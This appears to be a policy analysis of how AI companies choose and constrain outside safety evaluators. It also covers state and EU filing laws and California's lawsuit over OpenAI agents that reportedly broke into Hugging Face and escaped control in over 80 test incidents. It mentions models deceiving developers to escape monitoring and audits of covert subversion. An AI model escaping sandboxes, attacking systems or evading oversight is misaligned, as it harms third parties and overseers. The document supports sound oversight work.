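Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models, their alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but believes pooled or government sources should provide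 the money in the long term, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use AI. It runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. If Faculty found that Anthropic's models were unsafe, it would damage a product that its parent company helps clients adopt. Accounting firms have faced the same conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

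The Accenture deal is not exclusive. Accenture will also work for other AI developers, and Anthropic will use other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each one, although Accenture would still risk losing its joint business group with Anthropic.

METR has no such business to protect. According to AFP, it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing the companies' money doesn't settle whether METR is independent, because donors can have interests too.

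METR also depends on the companies for access to their models, which it can't buy elsewhere. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having given it access and free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. A company that disliked a finding could withdraw that access, even if it pays METR no fee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

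OpenAI set out its general approach in November 2025 in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, it pays assessors in money or subsidised computing, and never makes payment depend on positive results. Goodfire, one of the four evaluators OpenAI chose in November 2026, has a less common conflict of interest. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners may still hope for another offer.

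### What the companies could edit

METR accepted several limits in its spring 2026 pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company could leave the exercise without public notice. METR could reach its own conclusions, but it needed a company's approval to publish non-public facts about it. METR was also restrained in making unflattering claims about the companies.

Letting companies leave an assessment silently can distort a comparison between them even if every sentence in the final report is true. Suppose ten companies join, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave when they see how it is going. Readers would see one company in eight with serious problems instead of three in ten. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent this and would disadvantage only the companies that left.

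METR (2026) says at the start of its June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR needed this approval even though OpenAI had given it fairly generous access, supplying two versions of the model and the unedited text of the model's reasoning.

The terms for METR's September test of Claude Opus 5.5 were looser. According to Tom's Guide, METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

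The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can influence a report without censoring it. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Their researchers noticed gaps in the data and came back twice, for six days in total, but got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters. After OpenAI commented on the report, METR and Redwood revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also cut non-public information, though METR and Redwood said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

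METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing reflected a fear of deterring other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They were worried about access to a whole industry, while Gujarat's old auditors had to keep only one customer happy. Readers cannot tell how much this fear softened the text, but any softening would have favoured OpenAI, so its conduct was probably at least as bad as the report suggests.

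Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers also had too little time to analyse all the material themselves. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get little time, little information and limited access to models. The European code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

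### The October negotiations

By October Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators who would work inside the companies. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over publications, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one of them.

The companies denied parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. But it kept the right to comment on and approve the reports of new evaluators while they were learning how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

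Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly put such clauses in their contracts, but the effect depends on who decides what is confidential. If the company decides, it can in effect block any finding that rests on internal evidence, even though the evaluator formally controls the report.

### Anthropic's three tiers

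On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can make redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those in the third get access close to an employee's, and their rights to publish are similar to the second tier's.

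METR was the first evaluator in the third tier, and its six embedded researchers have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed. METR promised to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

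An evaluator's right to object to redactions helps readers judge them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read the unredacted version and assessed the cuts on four criteria, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Readers can worry less about the gaps if an evaluator has read the missing passages and says it accepts the reasons for cutting them. If it disagrees, they at least know there is a dispute.

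SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Starting with a small assignment is sensible, but an evaluator that hopes to reach a higher tier has a reason to avoid disputes with Anthropic during the trial period. Anthropic could remove that incentive by publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up.

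Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News. Some bank regulators cover their costs with fees from the banks, so inspectors can be independent even when the industry funds them. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or end their stay, because they work for the regulator and have legal powers. METR's six researchers are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

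In an earlier data pilot, Anthropic limited its review of outside researchers' work to four matters: user privacy, information that could help people misuse its models, confidential information and the accuracy of the research. The researchers could publish inconvenient findings. Such a list is much better than a general right of approval, but the accuracy item is open to abuse, since a company can call almost any unwelcome finding inaccurate. Evaluators can handle this by correcting factual errors themselves and printing the company's other objections next to their findings.

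### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It negotiated different terms with each of them.

A team of six from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's task is more like an audit than the others because it has definite statements to confirm or reject.

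Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

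METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two had preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.

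Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to debug training runs. That could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to checking, so someone else should do any later assessment of those training runs.

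| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No company approval; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
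| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Copies of the model from different stages of the run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | OpenAI's general practice is to redact confidential material and let evaluators disclose major redactions |
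| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers, for six weeks | Cannot tell the public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

The restriction on Transluce matters more than its short stay. OpenAI's unreleased models were the main source of the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders have fewer other ways to learn about a model they can't use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests were weak for such a model, the public would not hear about it from Transluce.

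The comparison also shows that the labels "OpenAI's evaluators" and "Anthropic's evaluators" are too coarse. In the table, METR has much wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so a reader who trusts METR still has to check the terms behind each report.

### When an employee tells the evaluator something

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. OpenAI, by contrast, chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

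Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off a monitor for two days during training, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it finds. If there are no logs, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account in writing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the account.

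OpenAI has a point, because an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. Accountants also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. The rule works well for events that leave records, but badly for what happens mostly in conversation, such as a manager telling the testers to hurry or a team deciding not to investigate a warning. In those cases the company decides whether a story about its own conduct becomes public.

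A disclosed refusal is still useful. When a company could easily confirm or refute a serious allegation and does neither, readers have reason to suspect that it is true. This works only if Apollo can describe what it asked for. Readers who see only "OpenAI declined one attestation" learn very little. They need a statement like "OpenAI declined to attest whether monitoring was on throughout the run" to know what to ask next.

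Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the four evaluators has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Evaluators could use old messages, which are hard to rehearse, to check what people say in interviews. But the messages also contain private remarks and plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by letting evaluators search only the channels related to a particular incident or training run.

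Even staff who are allowed to talk to an evaluator may say little if they are afraid. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this fear by stating in writing that employees may answer any question from an embedded evaluator without asking a manager first.

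### Trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could pass their secrets to rivals. The risk is real, because the field is small and METR works inside both companies. An evaluator who learned how one company trains its models faster could accidentally help the other by asking a well-informed question.

Reuters reported two proposals for preventing leaks. One would have company employees observe the evaluators, which might protect secrets but would discourage staff from talking frankly. The other would bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. Applying this rule to individuals would cause little disruption, but applying it to whole organisations would force METR to leave one of the two companies, and few other groups have its experience.

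The harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Competitors would value knowing how fast AI is improving a company's own research, and evaluators need to know it to judge whether humans might lose control of the process. This conflict arose in METR's heavily redacted November reports on Anthropic.

An evaluator can sometimes publish a range instead of an exact figure, or say only that the figure exceeds a threshold. The company and the evaluator could also appoint a referee, bound by confidentiality, who reads the full and edited reports and states publicly whether the cuts go further than secrecy requires. This is a stronger check than letting the evaluator object, because someone other than the company and the evaluator would have seen the full text.

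### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on embedded evaluation. By mid-October it had over 200 signatures. The signatories asked for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. They wrote that, at a minimum, evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have "other significant commercial business with them", or accept payment that depends on the findings.

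Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic seems to conflict with the condition on commercial business, unless the group counts as insignificant. The condition on payment is too weak if read literally. A Gujarat factory didn't need to tie the auditor's fee to the result, because it could choose another auditor the following year. A company that pays a flat fee for a six-week pilot and decides afterwards whether to renew has the same power. A fixed term of several years that the company can end only for stated reasons would protect the evaluator better than a ban on conditional payments.

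The signatories also let companies choose their own evaluators. This may be realistic while so few groups are qualified, since picking one at random from four or five would not change much. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against a handful of organisations controlling oversight, according to AFP. Training more evaluators would help with both problems, which is the best argument for the large sums Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend.

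In July 2026 METR described how outsiders could investigate an incident such as the Hugging Face attack by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether training had encouraged the behaviour. In October it asked companies to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. It also wrote that researchers running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". METR staff had earlier contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

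METR would gain more access and influence from these terms. But most of them also let readers judge its work, and a group that wanted only influence would have little reason to ask for full disclosure of its own limits.

### The case for accreditation

Auditing firms want AI evaluation to become more like their own profession. Desai argues for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of an evaluator's quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design safety controls and then reports favourably on them. She also thinks evaluations need both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine a company's controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

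Stricter entry requirements could bring her firm, Schellman, more business and keep out small research groups. She does acknowledge that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers. She cites as progress a joint scheme by the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter.

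Accreditation tests whether an auditor is competent and has suitable procedures, which matters in a field with few agreed methods. It does much less to make auditors report what they find when they have a reason not to. RINA was an accredited certifier when it approved Ali Enterprises, and Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval to work.

American accountants already face something closer to the Gujarat re-checks. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a public oversight board has inspected samples of listed companies' audits, visiting the largest audit firms every year. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory levy, so no single company can cut off the money. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the law makes independent directors responsible for this instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks.

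AI companies could adopt the last of these rules without waiting for a law. Each signatory of the White House accord promised a board committee, which could hire the evaluator, set the fee and decide whether to renew the contract. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests.

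## Filings with regulators

Outside evaluators see only what Anthropic and OpenAI agree to show them, and either company can let the arrangement lapse. By contrast, a company must submit any filing the law requires. A filing also differs from a press release because a court can penalise falsehoods in it and an official can ask for more information.

Suppose a company says on its website that it tests every model for hacking ability before its own staff use it. It can ignore a reporter who asks for the test dates. But if the law requires the company to report on those tests to an agency every three months, it can't legally skip a report, and an official who doubts one can demand the logs.

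Filings help outsiders less than they might seem to, because most of what AI companies file about severe dangers is secret. Some laws also send the documents to one office but give another the power to punish, and some let the company judge whether an event is serious enough to report.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

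A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with the reasons for it. It must also publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident) and describe how far outside evaluators took part.

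The company sends other documents only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates responses to earthquakes and wildfires. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company sends a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This is the part of the law that covers unreleased models, which system cards reveal least about. The company must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

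The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. As far as is known, nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the loss-of-control clause probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The deception clause might have, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk had materially increased.

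SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A large developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its framework. Promises in the framework are therefore enforceable even though the company wrote them voluntarily, which helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI keep a separate, more modest framework for legal purposes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

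### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53, and it covers the same class of large developers. They must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of demanding documents from the banks and insurers it supervises. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements. WXXI News reported in October 2026 (*NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*) that developers have to register from November.

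Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028. Audits required by law can still be dishonest, as they were in Gujarat, where factories had to commission one every year. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and how much of the report the public can read.

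California's 2026 laws SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with AI auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and let the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers, with some protection in court for developers that passed. Neither draft required companies to commission an audit. Legislators amended both bills before enactment, so anyone relying on them should cite the enacted sections rather than a summary of the bill.

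### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keep technical documents ready for the office.

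The Commission can demand further documents and test a model itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The code of practice fills in the timetable for companies that sign its safety chapter. They give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it, and normally a safety report on each model by the time it goes on sale in the EU. They must file a first report on an incident within a deadline that depends on the harm:

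- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI, which signed the code, traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a five-day reporting deadline would have expired on 25 July. The deadline may not have applied, because the code mainly concerns models on the EU market and the attack was driven mainly by an unreleased model. The code doesn't require the AI Office to tell the public whether it received a report.

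| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who files | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same class | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations |
| Private filings | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally quarterly; critical incidents | Registration; critical incidents | Notifications, serious incidents, documents on request; from code signatories, frameworks and model reports |
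| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What the public reads | Framework and a report on each model | Framework and a report on each model | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to manage the risk |
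| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion. The American laws therefore rely more on embarrassment, which works only if the public hears about the violation.

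### The framework that Washington kept private

The federal government has no equivalent law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a process for reviewing frontier models, and in early August the White House presented the result to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

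The known details of the framework come from unnamed sources and press reports. Developers can choose to hand over a model, preferably nearly finished, for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies review the model, which the government holds in a high-security environment where access is logged. Axios also reported limits on employees' access. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which few other rules do.

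Submission is voluntary, so a company that skips it has broken no duty. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a government agency is still a federal crime, even in a document that nobody required. The larger problem is that when a company announces that the government has reviewed its new model, outsiders don't know which dangers the officials looked for or what would have counted as failing. A company would be about as likely to make this announcement about a dangerous model as about a safe one.

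Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group in Washington, objected at once that a framework known only to the companies "doesn't work". On 9 September ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, asked Trump to release it. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages for confidentiality or national security, but said it must disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could entrench them, and said Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

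The administration could meet this request without revealing how to attack a model. It could publish the definition of a covered model, the categories of risk, the review period and who makes the decision, and keep the test questions secret. But Trump's order lets officials classify the process for designating a covered model, so the signatories may not get the definition.

Congress could replace the arrangement with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The bill was new in August and has not become law, so it does not yet bind any company. In mid-November Congress was still debating AI regulation, including a proposal for compulsory independent security audits, according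 to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The subpoena contained further questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would provide information about the incident and its response.

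On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI's operating company and nonprofit foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, the state knows roughly how many incidents there were but not what happened in most of them.

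OpenAI counted these cases itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A company with a broad definition of lost control would report more cases than one that counted only break-ins, so the figure can't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than its rivals' agents. The figure is probably an accurate report of what OpenAI told the state, because OpenAI could easily refute an invented admission, and Pusateri's statements to the Associated Press and CBS News after the filing don't dispute it.

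The state's first claim is deception under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, sealed environments strong enough to prevent harm outside. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading. It says that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments on models, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

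The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. For this claim, the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. It argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society, according to IBTimes UK. Reuters reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of disrupting local organisations and services. In 2017 a Californian appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint who had promoted it for use inside homes, but in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected similar claims against opioid manufacturers. A claim over software agents that get into other people's computers is a new kind of nuisance case.

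Bonta wants court orders that make OpenAI change its practices, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

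Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for disclosing misbehaviour, and said the company would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general. His first point has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. But other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's own assurances true, and the published reply doesn't address the complaint about withheld details.

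No court has ruled on any of these claims, and a judge could dismiss some of them before either side presents evidence. The state's lawyers allege the facts "based on information and belief", the usual phrase for facts that a party believes but has yet to prove.

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, both much older than the AI industry, but not SB 53. The state may have thought the older laws easier to apply, given SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The suit may also reveal more than the filings do, because it lets the state obtain documents and question witnesses under oath, and court papers are generally public unless the judge seals them.

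### When a pledge becomes a liability

California's deception claim rests on OpenAI's voluntary public statements. The leading precedent is a case against Nike, which in the 1990s answered criticism of its Asian factories with press releases and letters saying that workers there received legal wages and had safe conditions. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, alleging that the statements were false. Nike replied that they were part of a public debate and so protected by the constitution. In 2002 the California Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that the state can apply its false advertising laws when a company makes factual claims about its own operations to potential customers in order to sell its products. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding, and Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether its statements were false.

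Some safety statements are easier to challenge as deceptive than others. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for a court to test. "We run these tests in an isolated environment" is a factual claim about the present, so it is misleading if engineers have left the environment open. A promise about the future falls between the two, because companies may change their plans. To show that "we will have outsiders test every model" was deceptive, a plaintiff would normally have to prove that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. Campaigners who want a statement with legal weight can ask the company to report regularly on what it has done, as well as what it intends to do.

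A statement must also matter to the people who read it. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's test environment, and OpenAI could argue that nobody bought ChatGPT for that reason. Business customers would make better witnesses, because they often ask about security before signing a contract.

Private groups can sue too, but it is harder for them. On 12 November the consumer organisation Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Since 2004, when voters tightened the law, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, so Kasky probably couldn't bring his case today. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by accepting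 that staff time spent countering an unlawful practice can count as a loss. Other states have their own laws against deception. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had falsely assured users their product was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

The FTC can act nationally, and it treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, and Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has not announced any charges, and an inquiry does not establish that a company broke the law. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to obtain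 an order and then penalise breaches of it, as it did with Facebook.

Companies sometimes make promises directly to a regulator to get something they want. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office in 2025 during its restructuring. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition has since asked him to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance and adherence to those commitments adequately protect the nonprofit's assets. Such a promise is more useful to campaigners than a blog post because it is signed and dated, and an official can demand that the company account for it.

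Liability can also lead companies to say less, since it is easier for lawyers to remove a precise promise than to guarantee that the company will keep it. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework that covers particular subjects, but a company can still fill the framework with promises that are almost impossible to break.

### What outsiders can find out

There are some good reasons to keep filings secret. A report on how a model escaped its test environment could help others repeat the escape, and companies would probably report less candidly if rivals could read every filing. But secrecy leaves the public to judge a company mostly by whether its regulator takes action.

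A regulator's silence about a company is stronger evidence that the company kept its pledges when the regulator often accuses violators in public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 companies kept their pledges and that regulators never accuse an innocent one. If regulators publicly accuse one in ten of the companies that broke their pledges, a reader who sees no accusation against a company should raise their confidence that it kept its pledges only from 60% to about 63%. If regulators accuse half, confidence should rise to 75%. A regulator that never publishes anything gives outsiders no evidence either way, even if it does excellent work in private.

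Anyone can ask a public agency for its records, but the exemptions are broad. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries about internal use from California's Public Records Act. That act also exempts the attorney general's investigation files, so a request for OpenAI's answers to the subpoena would probably fail. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

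Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, agencies can withhold classified material, trade secrets and confidential business information. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that agencies no longer have to show that disclosing business information would cause substantial competitive harm in order to withhold it. EU rules let institutions withhold documents whose release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

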